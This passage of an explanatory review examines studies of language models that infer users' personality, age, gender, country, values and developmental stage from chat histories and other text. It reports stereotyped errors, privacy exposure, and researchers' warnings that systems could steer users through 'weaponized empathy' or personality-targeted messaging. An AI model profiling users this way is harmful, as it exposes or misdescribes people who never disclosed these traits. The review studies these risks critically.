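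This is a relative gain, not a gain of 44 percentage points. If the three levels were equally common, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a 44% improvement would raise that to 48%, so the model would still misclassify more than half of the people. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, 48% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. That would be close to the 0.44 that GPT-4 reached when it could ask its own questions, and a strong result for text that wasn't elicited to assess personality.

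However, the result applies to one trait in one kind of chat. Five traits and several kinds of chat give many combinations to test, and the best of many noisy results usually look better than they would in a second sample. People who talk to ChatGPT about their relationships may also differ from people who do not, so the result may not hold for someone who uses it only for code.

The topic effect is plausible because someone asking for advice about a partner or a quarrel with friends is likely to mention how much company they want and how they behave around others. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) adds that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness. This link is less obvious, and such chats are probably rare, since religion accounted for only about 1% of all messages in the logs from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.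 The result therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### "Up to 61% accuracy"

Press reports reduced the study to a single figure. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model detected users' traits with "up to 61 % accuracy". The article gives no baseline, so readers can't tell from this figure whether the model is excellent or nearly useless.

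If 60% of the donors were at the middle level of agreeableness, always answering "medium" would score 60%, and a model with 61% accuracy would have learned almost nothing. If a third of the donors were at each level, 61% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.74, higher than any result from the interviews and chats in which someone asked the questions. A correlation that high is hard to believe for a small model reading task requests, so unequal group sizes probably explain much of the 61%.

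Baselines may also explain why the press reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is neuroticism scored in reverse, so the reports differ only over agreeableness and extraversion. If most donors were at the same level of agreeableness, a model could be most accurate on that trait by guessing that level every time, while extraversion showed the largest gain over its baseline.

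RBC-Ukraine also writes that a chat history is enough for "an accurate psychological profile". A profile combines all five traits. If a model were right 61% of the time on each trait and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for about 8% of people.

### Guessing age, gender and country

Researchers can check a model's guesses about age, gender and country against facts, so mistakes are easier to see than in guesses about personality. In 2023 The Decoder reported on a study from ETH Zurich in which GPT-4 inferred attributes such as location, income and gender from Reddit profiles, with up to 85% of first guesses correct.

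Zaman and Garimella tested whether inference from chat history still works after removing messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. That left 1,057 people with enough text: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B guessed each attribute 20 times per person, first from the earliest 5% of the remaining history, then from the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each guess.

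| Attribute | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | Model, first 5% of history | Model, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Age (four brackets) | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| Country | 43% | 59% | 81% |

The language model beat the fixed answer on all three attributes, though by only ten points for gender. Zaman and Garimella also compared it with a conventional classifier that they trained on the donors' messages. They scored both with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of each group a system finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The language model scored 0.76 to the classifier's 0.64 for gender and 0.86 to 0.52 for country, but only 0.51 to 0.48 for age.

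The filter left the user's language in place, which makes the result for country less surprising. In this group, Portuguese is strong evidence that a user is from Brazil. If all the Brazilian donors wrote in Portuguese, guessing Brazil for Portuguese writers and India for everyone else would be right about 63% of the time. That is more accurate than the model was with the first 5% of each history, although the model had to choose from every country in the world rather than two.

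### Errors that follow stereotypes

The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that users who wrote about technical subjects were male, that users with technical skill lived in Western countries, that users who wrote fluent English were American, and that users with contemporary interests were young.

The model's errors fit these assumptions well, and they are better evidence than its stated reasons, because the reasons a model gives are not always what produced its answer. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. With the full histories, it did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom.

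The model got the country wrong for about a quarter of Nigerian users and half of Pakistani users, roughly 140 people in all. Zaman and Garimella overstate slightly when they write that it took these users for Americans or Britons, because it gave only 113 American or British answers across all four countries. Its precision for India implies that it wrongly described about 60 people as Indian, many of them probably Pakistani.

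The errors seem to extend beyond chat. Of the donors in India, 212 also supplied their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The same model failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of these sources, so its assumptions about older people appear to carry over to other kinds of data.

### Exposed or misdescribed

Zaman and Garimella conclude that such guesses cause two different harms. The model exposes people who match its assumptions by correctly inferring something they chose not to say, as with a young man who asks about Linux. It misdescribes people who don't match. A woman who asks the same questions is profiled as a man, and a 50-year-old who discusses 3D modelling software is profiled as a 30-year-old. Deleting what users say about themselves prevents neither harm and may worsen misdescription by removing the sentence that would have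 corrected the model.

Two-thirds of the donors were men, so always guessing "male" would be right 66% of the time. The model was right 79% of the time when it guessed "male", so the typical man lost little privacy. When it guessed "female", it was right 76% of the time, although only 34% of donors were women. The women it correctly identified were therefore the most exposed people in the study, but it mistook almost as many other women for men.

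Personality estimates could go wrong in a similar way. A system might give a programmer the traits it associates with programmers in general, though nobody has shown how often this happens with chat logs. Cögendez and colleagues trained and tested their models on donors from two rich English-speaking countries, so their accuracy figures may not hold for users in Lagos or Karachi, who may express politeness or directness differently.

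### How much history, and about what

According to Desmarais, the personality models did best with longer chat histories. But people with longer histories are also heavier users, and their personalities may be easier to infer for other reasons.

Zaman and Garimella avoid that problem by testing the same people at 20 points in their histories. For gender, the model beat the fixed answer by ten percentage points, and about seven of those came from the first 5% of messages. Accuracy for age rose more slowly and unevenly. It was 52% with the first 60% of the history, 43% with 65%, and 53% with 70%. For Brazilians, accuracy on country fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it.

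The study's other measure of speed is how much of a user's history the model needed before its guess became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% for men and 20% for women. The men's figure is low partly because the model guesses "male" by default. A program that always answered "male" would be correct about every man from the first message.

Inferring personality is probably more like inferring age than gender, since personality shows in many small clues. In the stress interviews, accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 words, perhaps because the rest of the interview covered the same topics. A chat history adds new subjects and different days, so one bad week affects the estimate less. But further questions about a subject the user has already asked about many times, such as Python, are unlikely to add much.

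A single conversation can reveal a lot when it is about the user. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured this in 240 artificial conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, with profiles drawn from an American health survey, and another model played the chatbot. Claude's instructions were to treat the users' personal information as private and deflect sensitive questions. A separate model then tried to recover 21 facts about each user from the conversation, including age, occupation and severity of depression.

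It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the facts it attempted. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, which is unsurprising given the subject. More unexpectedly, exposure was not concentrated in the longer conversations or among the most distressed users. Wang and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which is what a user says, from exposure, which is what a system can work out. Answering vaguely limits disclosure but may not limit exposure.

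The simulation let the researchers know the true answers without putting real patients at risk. But a language model that plays a depressed person may rely on familiar signs of depression, which another language model can easily recognise. Real people are probably less predictable, so these percentages may be too high.

Whether chat reveals more than other records also depends on the subject. Among the 212 Indian donors, ChatGPT logs were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference. Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches were better for religion, which people revealed by looking up prayers and rituals. People who avoid personal subjects in chat may already have searched for them online.

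### Small advantages across many users

Desmarais reports that the researchers consider the risk to individuals quite small but see "major risks at large scale". Both can be true of the same model. Suppose a campaign writes one version of a message for people above average in extraversion and another for people below average. Suppose 2% of people respond to the version written for them and 1% to the other. If the campaign assigns the versions at random to a million people, it gets about 15,000 responses.

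With guesses that correlate at 0.12 with the truth, 54% of people receive the right version and the total rises to 15,400. At a correlation of 0.44, the total reaches about 16,500. The first gain is only 400 people, though that could decide a close local election. Whether messages matched to personality work better, and by how much, is a separate question about persuasion.

The campaign can also ignore most of its guesses. If it writes only to the tenth of people with the highest predicted extraversion, about 58% of them will actually be above average, even at a correlation of 0.12, and errors about everyone else matter little. A chatbot that stores a guess about every user can't set its errors aside as easily. At the same correlation, it would place 460,000 of a million people on the wrong side of the average, and it might keep treating them based on that mistake.

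The researchers want tools that remove unnecessary personal information on the user's device before a message reaches the provider, according to RBC-Ukraine. Such a filter would keep names, addresses and diagnoses out of the log. It would be less effective at hiding personality, because many of the clues are in the subjects people raise and the way they write, which the filter couldn't hide without changing the user's question.

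## Inferring values

To infer someone's values, a system needs evidence of what they put first when two goals conflict. Many messages to a chatbot contain no such conflict. Someone who asks for a packing list for a mountain hike probably wants both safety and excitement, but the request doesn't show which they would give up. People also write about values they reject, so the subject of a message can be misleading.

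### A circle of goals

Schwartz's theory arranges the basic values in a circle according to how well their goals fit together. The list below follows the order of the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Opposite value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | Security |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement | Conformity |
| Hedonism | pleasure | Tradition |
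| Achievement | success through competence | Benevolence |
| Power | status and control | Universalism |
| Security | safety and stability | Self-direction |
| Conformity | restraint in line with social norms | Stimulation |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs | Hedonism |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | Achievement |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | Power |

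Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person who takes up rock climbing can pursue novelty and pleasure at the same time. Opposite values are in tension. Someone who gives up a steady job to travel, for example, gains excitement but may go against their family's expectations. The theory also sorts the ten values into four larger groups: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually hedonism), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

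In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) explain that the theory treats the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel. The later version divides the same circle more finely into nineteen values, for example by splitting security into personal safety and the stability of society. A system that mistakes tradition for conformity therefore makes a smaller error than one that mistakes it for hedonism.

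### Why the ranking matters more than the ratings

The questionnaire for the nineteen values has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, such as "It is important to her to form her views independently." People rate how much each description resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so a raw score of 5 can mean different things for different people. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) corrected for this by centring the scores, subtracting each person's average rating from each of their value scores.

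Here are two invented people and, to keep the sums short, only four values:

| | Ana's rating | Ana, centred | Ben's rating | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | -1 | 1 | -2 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ana and Ben give self-direction the same rating, but it is Ben's highest priority and only a middling one for Ana. Ana rates security two points higher than Ben does, yet it has the same place in both profiles. The centred scores suggest that Ben would choose independence over safety if he had to. A reader could infer this from the raw scores too, but only by reading his whole column. However, if Ana really does care more than Ben about everything, the centred scores no longer show it.

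Centring also spreads errors from one value to the others. Suppose a model scores five of the nineteen values at 2 because the user never mentioned them, when the user would have answered 4. The user's average then falls by about half a point, which makes each of the other fourteen values appear that much more important than it should.

### A letter about the family farm

Consider this message to a chatbot:

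> My dad says the farm has to stay in the family, like it has for four generations. I'm selling my share anyway. Help me tell him without starting a war.

A system could label the values that the text expresses, which clearly include tradition, though that value is the father's. It could instead estimate the writer's own values. The message would then be evidence that the writer gives less weight to tradition and perhaps more to self-direction, unless the writer is selling to pay off a debt. Or the system could predict a choice, such as whether the writer would accept a lower price from a cousin who promised to keep farming. That choice depends on the writer's values, but also on the price, the debt and how the father reacts to the letter.

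Each of these tasks needs its own check, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. A system that labels the letter "tradition" is correct, but if it adds that label to the writer's profile, the profile is wrong. Researchers can compare labels with other readers' judgments, and estimates of a person's values with that person's questionnaire. To check a prediction, they need to see what the person chooses. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which concerns language models that simulate people, uses tests of this kind, including a charity game in which helping others costs money.

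This mistake is easy to make because common datasets do not record whose value a text expresses or whether the writer shares it. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses sentences from news articles and political manifestos. The original labels separated values that a sentence presents as attained from values it presents as constrained, but the paper merges the two because it tests only whether a value is present.

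Even the presence of a value was hard to detect. About half of the sentences had no value label, and most of the others had only one of the nineteen possible labels. The best trained model had a macro-F1 score of 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common values equal weight. The best zero-shot language model, Mistral Large from July 2024, scored 0.24. Adding short notes about relevant values to the input raised the scores slightly, but it also made models assign those values to sentences that only touched on the same topic. Yeste and Rosso discourage using such labels to profile individuals.

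### Readers disagree too

Inferring values is difficult partly because people disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from the social network X on the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts after some training and a short qualifying test. In one post, the writer pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw humility because they took the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly, while others saw little or none.

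Across all the posts, two people's rankings of the values in the same post correlated at only 0.20 on average. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because most ratings were 0. If two people each see a different faint value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on the other seventeen values. The disagreement is still considerable on a simpler measure, with a typical rating differing from the average of the other raters by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale.

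Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

Zero-shot GPT-4o agreed with individual raters a little less than they agreed with each other (0.17). After fine-tuning on 600 posts that people had largely agreed about, it reached 0.29. Another model, which also used each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, reached 0.33. These results show improvement in predicting what a particular reader will see in a post. Nobody asked the writers about their own values, so the results don't show how well the models infer them.

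### Which values models confuse

Models' errors also follow a pattern. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 20 language models and asked which of ten values each text mainly expressed. The models named the expected value 68% of the time, against 10% for random guessing, and had it among their top three choices 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, named the expected value for 86% of the texts.

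These texts were fairly easy because they included only the candidates on which two other models agreed, about a third of the total. Individual human annotators chose the expected value 78% of the time. Gemma's higher score does not show that it infers values better than people do, because models had picked the expected answers.

About half of the errors were between neighbours on the circle, roughly twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce. Many of these errors ran mostly one way:

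| Expected value | Value named instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

A model that mistakes universalism for benevolence interprets a demand for equal access as kindness. Confusing conformity with security matters for the office worker who wrote that the sign-off rule "is there for a reason". The worker may respect the rule because it is a rule, which reflects conformity, or because it prevents an accident, which reflects security. The message supports both readings, and these models would lean towards security.

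Across all the texts, the models' answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. One-sided errors like these do not cancel out as messages accumulate. The size of each error also varied greatly between models, and one coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could therefore change a user's profile even if the user had written nothing new.

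### A month with a chatbot called Day

Yun and colleagues asked people to judge what a model had concluded about their values. The researchers recruited 20 participants in their twenties from their own personal and professional networks. Together, the participants described 15 cultural identities. In summer 2025, each chatted with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to act as a close human friend. The researchers planned at least eight sessions per participant over about a month. On average, participants sent 159 messages, and their first and last sessions were 24 days apart.

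According to the paper, Day's basic instructions did not mention values. However, before each session another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier chats and wrote Day a strategy for the next one, and one version of Gemini's prompt included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The conversations therefore fall somewhere between ordinary chat and elicited text.

In a two-hour interview, participants then examined three kinds of output. The first was a map of the topics they had talked about, with the feelings the model had attached to each. On average, they gave it 3.95 out of 5 for how accurately it showed their values. Several noticed that it reflected what they had happened to discuss. One woman who had talked mostly about work pointed out that her job was only part of her life.

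Next, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and three were questions that participants themselves would ask a possible friend. Each question had four answers, and participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it.

| What the model had to work with | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
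|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Instructions to be the person's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on chats did well, but those based on nineteen questionnaire scores did nearly as well. With 20 people, the differences are too small to mean much. The ratings also reflected both the position an answer took and how it sounded, and only the model that had read the chats could copy someone's phrasing. This was the closest the study came to predicting choices, though not very close, because it is easier for a model to write an answer that people agree sounds like them than to predict what they will do.

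Last, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the 57-item questionnaire on each person's behalf and explained every answer. Participants compared a chart of these results with a chart of their own answers, again without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the chart of their own answers represented them better, and five (25%) preferred the model's. If the two charts had been equally convincing, a majority at least this large would have preferred their own answers only about 2% of the time. In a larger group, the share preferring the model's chart could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. One of the five had misread some questions. Another, who was Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

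The model's ratings exactly matched people's own 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Weighted kappa, with squared weights, ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 across the nineteen values, with a median of 0.26. Agreement was highest for humility and achievement. For independence of thought, three-quarters of the ratings were within a point but kappa was almost zero, probably because nearly everyone rates that value highly and the model did the same. Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.58 between the model's scores and the questionnaire's at the level of whole values. This figure is not comparable to the correlations for personality traits, because if most people rank kindness above wealth, a program that gave everyone the same typical profile would also correlate fairly well with the questionnaire.

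### How the model went wrong

The model's explanations show where some of its errors came from. One man rated a secure and stable country at 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read this reasoning he began to agree with it, although nothing in the chats had contradicted his first answer. Another man rated his wish to be wealthy at 5, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. A woman who had described herself as embarrassed to exist got the top score for avoiding public shame, which she had rated at 3. She said she did not much care what others thought of her, so the error apparently came from treating a private feeling as concern for her image.

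Overall, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues did not quantify either bias, and they suspect that both come from the model's training data. Self-direction is an openness value and tradition is a conservation value, so the biases run in the same direction as those Chetvergov and colleagues found in other models with Russian texts. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, though Yun and colleagues studied a small, young group.

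By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and seven thought it can have them. The first figure measures how persuasive the experience was. Some participants changed their view of themselves after reading a fluent explanation, though fluency is no evidence of accuracy. Seventeen worried about companies building value profiles. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding to steer people.

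### A separate profile for each relationship

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, September 2026) describes a system that does not treat silence as rejection. The system analyses people's chats with each other rather than with an AI. Eighteen people, mostly students, supplied 79 chat logs from services such as WhatsApp and Discord, each covering their chats with one person or group. The software splits each log into separate conversations wherever there is a gap of two hours, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scores each conversation separately.

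The model rates each of the ten values from 1 to 5 or answers "no data". It may give a 1 only if the person rejects the value or acts against it. In early tests without the "no data" option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up.

The model also states, from 0 to 100, how much insight the conversation offers and how much evidence there is for each rating. The software uses these figures to weight the rating:

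(0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × evidence/100

Suppose one conversation gets a 5 for achievement, with an insight score of 100 and an evidence score of 80, so its weight is 0.8. Another gets a 2, with an insight score of 25 and an evidence score of 50, so its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 4.4, compared with 3.5 if both counted equally. This weighting makes sense only if the model rates its own evidence accurately, and Piastra and Catellani's results for personality give some reason to doubt that it does.

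Some values came up much more often than others. Self-direction, stimulation and conformity had ratings in more than 94% of conversations, but tradition had them in only 18%. This may be another reason for the low tradition scores in the study of Day. If people rarely talk about tradition and a model scores unmentioned values as unimportant, it will underestimate tradition even without any bias from its training.

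The profiles differed between relationships. Using only the value ratings from a new conversation, a simple program picked the right relationship 37% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. When neutral answers were excluded, they agreed with the system 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found, so smaller ones remain untested.

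Some differences came from a person's role. One student scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Others came from the subject. One man's messages to a video game group scored high on achievement because the group's aim was to finish games as fast as possible. The model also took jokes literally, and gave one man a low universalism score because of a joke with his mother.

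Across 5,869 conversations, ratings of neighbouring values tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.26) and ratings of opposite values tended to move in opposite directions (-0.17), as Schwartz's circle of values predicts. Koo and colleagues take this as support for their ratings, but the support is weaker than it seems because the prompt told the model that it specialised in Schwartz's theory. The pattern could therefore partly reflect what the model had learned about the theory.

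### Is there one profile to find?

Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, which implies that each person has one general ranking. Yun and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both say that such rankings are fairly stable over time, but they cite the same 2003 article by Bardi and Schwartz, so they are not independent evidence. A person with a stable ranking can still show different values in different relationships, because in Schwartz's account a value affects what people do when the situation makes it relevant. A gaming group gives its members many chances to show achievement and few to show concern for the environment, whatever they care about most. One participant in *Value Faces* read her results this way, saying that the values that stayed constant described her and the ones that varied described how she treats different people.

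The first objection is that no text shows the general ranking directly. Koo and colleagues argue that the values someone expresses in a relationship are worth describing in their own right and should not automatically count as a noisy measure of something deeper. They do not treat any of the profiles, or the questionnaire, as the authentic one. Some rankings also seem to change. One woman's universalism rose over several years of messages to friends, which she connected with her move from the political right to the left. Yun and colleagues add that a profile can turn a temporary state, such as stress before an exam, into a lasting description, and that people may come to see themselves as the profile describes them. If reading a model's explanation changes how someone would answer the questionnaire, it also changes the standard used to check the model.

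The two positions lead to different predictions. If a single ranking of values shapes everything a person writes, then a profile from their work messages should help predict what they choose at home, and the average of their profiles across enough relationships should come close to their questionnaire results. If not, each profile should predict choices well only in the setting it came from. *Value Faces* collected both chat logs and questionnaires, but its main tests compare relationships with one another. Neither it nor the study of Day tested predictions of real choices.

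The requests a chatbot uses to profile someone record only how that person deals with a tool. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may observe every religious holiday with their family and never have a reason to ask a chatbot about it.

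## Inferring developmental stage

Two people who both rank tradition first would have the same values profile, even if one keeps family customs because their relatives do and the other kept them after thinking hard about giving them up. Developmental stages are meant to capture that difference in reasoning, and stage theories hold that people move through the stages in a predictable order.

### Loevinger, Cook-Greuter and Kegan

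Jane Loevinger used the word "ego" for the part of personality that turns experience into coherent meaning. *A growing concern for meaning* (Osin, Voevodina and Kostenko, 2023) describes the nine stages of her theory, which differ in how people control their impulses, relate to others and think. The earliest is pre-conscious, so no test can assess it. Susanne Cook-Greuter later reworked the upper end of the scale and renamed the stages. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026) lists the current names.

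| Loevinger's stage | Cook-Greuter's name and number | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | | acts on immediate feelings and wants |
| Self-Protective | Self-Centric (2/3) | tries to control the surroundings to get what they want |
| Conformist | Group-Centric (3) | identifies with a group, follows its rules and wants to belong |
| Self-Aware | Skill-Centric (3/4) | begins to notice exceptions to rules, and an inner life of their own |
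| Conscientious | Self-Determining (4) | judges by standards and ideals they have examined for themselves |
| Individualistic | Self-Questioning (4/5) | sees people as whole personalities and tries to balance wishes with obligations |
| Autonomous | Self-Actualizing (5) | accepts that some conflicts have no solution and looks for self-fulfilment |
| Integrated | Construct-Aware (5/6) | searches for identity, and resembles the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "self-actualizing" person |
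| | Unitive (6) | sees the self as part of something larger |

The Conscientious stage has little to do with the Big Five trait of conscientiousness. A tidy, punctual person can be at almost any stage. Most adults seem to be in the middle of the scale. Of the Russian-speaking adults Osin and colleagues tested, 38% were Self-Aware, 27% were Conscientious, and only 11% were at any later stage.

The psychologist Robert Kegan's theory has five stages, often called orders of mind, which depend on what a person can examine about themselves. Someone who always gives in when a friend is upset, and has never noticed it, is "subject" to the friend's feelings. Once they can say "I always give in when she's upset", the habit has become an "object" that they can look at and perhaps change.

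Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) summarise the stages in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*. At Stage 1, which is rare in adults, people are ruled by immediate impulses. At Stage 2, they pursue their own concrete interests and treat rules as obstacles or tools. At Stage 3, the "socialized mind", they take their identity from relationships and others' expectations. At Stage 4, the "self-authoring mind", they have their own system of values and can use it to reject outside rules. At Stage 5, they can compare several such systems and tolerate contradictions between them. Most adults are at Stage 3, at Stage 4, or in a transition between the two that raters write as 3/4.

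### Scoring how an answer is built

In Loevinger's test, people complete 36 unfinished sentences, called stems, such as "Rules are..." or "When I am criticized...", however they like. According to *Brain Structure and Functional Connectivity Correlate with Psychosocial Development*, the test is based on the assumption that language reveals the structure of a person's thinking. Raters therefore look more at how an answer is put together than at the opinion it expresses.

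Bronlet lists expert scores for completions of one stem, "A good boss...", that show the distinction. "Is your friend" scored 3, the Group-Centric stage, while an answer that a good boss is considerate and cares about employees' well-being scored 4, the Self-Determining stage. Both answers describe a kind boss, but the first puts the boss in a single category, defined by closeness to the speaker, while the second names a quality and covers everyone who works for the boss. "Provides opportunities for learning" also scored 4, although it is about training rather than kindness. One answer scored 5.5, apparently because the writer questioned the stem itself by calling a good boss "a judgment from a point of view".

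A single answer is weak evidence of a person's stage. The experts gave "Rules are there to protect us" only 2.5, but someone who could defend that view at length might write the same words in a hurry. Raters therefore score every completion using a manual of examples, then combine the scores into one overall stage. Certification in Cook-Greuter's system takes long training because raters must match the standard scores exactly about 85% of the time. Kegan's method is slower still because it requires a 60 to 90 minute interview and a certified coder to interpret it.

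### A system that learned from expert scores

Madl and Cook-Greuter set out to automate this work. They tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on 14,264 pairs of judgements drawn mainly from Cook-Greuter's manual. One judgement in each pair fitted the example answer, and the other came from a similar-looking answer one stage away. The researchers then froze the model.

Next they used an evolutionary algorithm to develop rubrics, which are short instructions for the model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 on one quality. The first rubrics came from four areas that Loevinger had identified, including impulse control and relations with other people. In each round the model rewrote some rubrics and merged others. The program tested how well the ratings predicted the stages that human experts had given to 43,933 answers in earlier research, and it dropped rubrics that added nothing.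 It stopped once ten rounds had improved the result by less than 1%.

This process left 75 rubrics, which the researchers grouped into eight "maturity indicators", such as relational maturity, holistic thinking and ethical alignment. They added a ninth, language complexity, which ordinary code calculates from features such as sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. To assess a person, the model rates each completion on every rubric and averages the ratings over the whole test. A simple classifier, fitted to expert ratings, then converts the averages into a stage.

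On 851 people whose answers had played no part in developing the rubrics, the system named the same stage as the expert 86.1% of the time. The weighted kappa, with squared weights, was 0.93. Simpler methods did much worse:

| Method | Exact agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| Always naming the commonest stage | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o with the scoring manual | 40.1% |
| o3 with the scoring manual | 44.9% |
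| The tuned model, asked for the stage directly | 59.2% |
| Language complexity alone | 63.2% |
| The full system | 86.1% |

The expert was Cook-Greuter, the paper's second author. She rated all 851 tests, and the classifier was trained on her ratings, then tested on people whose tests had been left out of the training. The result therefore shows that a machine can reproduce her judgement. The classifier had an advantage over human raters who reach 85%, because it was fitted to the ratings of the person it was compared with.

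A blinded check on 47 more people is fairer, because a different rater scored the tests and neither the rater nor the system had access to the other's results. Their results agreed for 40 of the 47 people (85.1%), though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The check rules out dependence on one person's scoring habits, but the rater had trained with Cook-Greuter's firm, so the agreement could still depend on how that school scores. Madl and Cook-Greuter acknowledge that every measure of ego development depends on someone's scoring. They also cite evidence from outside the scoring system, such as a correlation of 0.47 in the same sample between their indicator of emotional integration and a test of emotional reasoning.

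The comparison with GPT-4o and o3 is uncertain because they may not have scored the same 851 tests as the full system. The methods section describes them as doing the same task, but according to the ethics statement, OpenAI received only examples from the scoring manual and no participants' data. The prompt also told the two models to output the stage "and nothing else", so they could not include an explanation. Both models are old (August 2024 and April 2025), and the figures do not show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do with a better prompt.

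The system's range is also narrow. None of the 851 people were at the Group-Centric stage or below, whereas nearly a quarter of Osin and colleagues' sample were, so the 86.1% doesn't measure how well the system would place people at those stages. At the top, it recognised only 20 of the 30 people at the Construct-Aware stage.

### Three questions for GPT-4o

Bronlet prompted GPT-4o to judge sentences instead of training a model. He used STAGES, a scoring method by Terri O'Fallon that breaks the judgement into three questions: whether a sentence is about concrete things, abstract ideas or awareness itself, whether it focuses on an individual or a group, and whether its subject is active or passive. Together, the answers give a level from 1 to 6.5 in half-steps.

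In Bronlet's table of scores, GPT-4o and the experts matched exactly on only 21 of 58 sentences (36%), although their weighted kappa was 0.78, close to the tuned system's. Kappa can be high despite few exact matches because squared weights penalize small misses only lightly. The sentences also ranged from "Education exists" to a reflection on Lao Tsu, which made it easy to get the broad order right. Some misses can still be large. When one writer hoped that humanity would adopt an "integral way of thinking", the experts gave the sentence a 4 and GPT-4o gave it 6.5, the highest level, apparently because the vocabulary resembles that of people at late stages.

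Bronlet also averaged scores over random sets of ten sentences and found a weighted kappa of 0.71. Each set mixed sentences from different people, so the result does not show how accurately the method would place one person who wrote all ten. He says at the start that he does not intend the method for assessing individuals, though his discussion lists individuals among those it could score.

### Simulated people and real ones

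Xiao and colleagues wrote a shorter test based on Kegan's theory. It has 20 stems, ten about the respondent ("When a promise is broken...") and ten about someone else ("When a person sees someone make a sacrifice for others..."). Xiao and colleagues included the second set because some respondents give polite answers about themselves but reveal more complex reasoning when they discuss others.

The researchers first tested twelve language models on invented people. They took 23 descriptions of people at known stages from books and articles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the test six times as each person. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the intended stage in all 138 completed tests. GPT 5.5 did so in 93% of them, and Mistral 3 Large in 49%.

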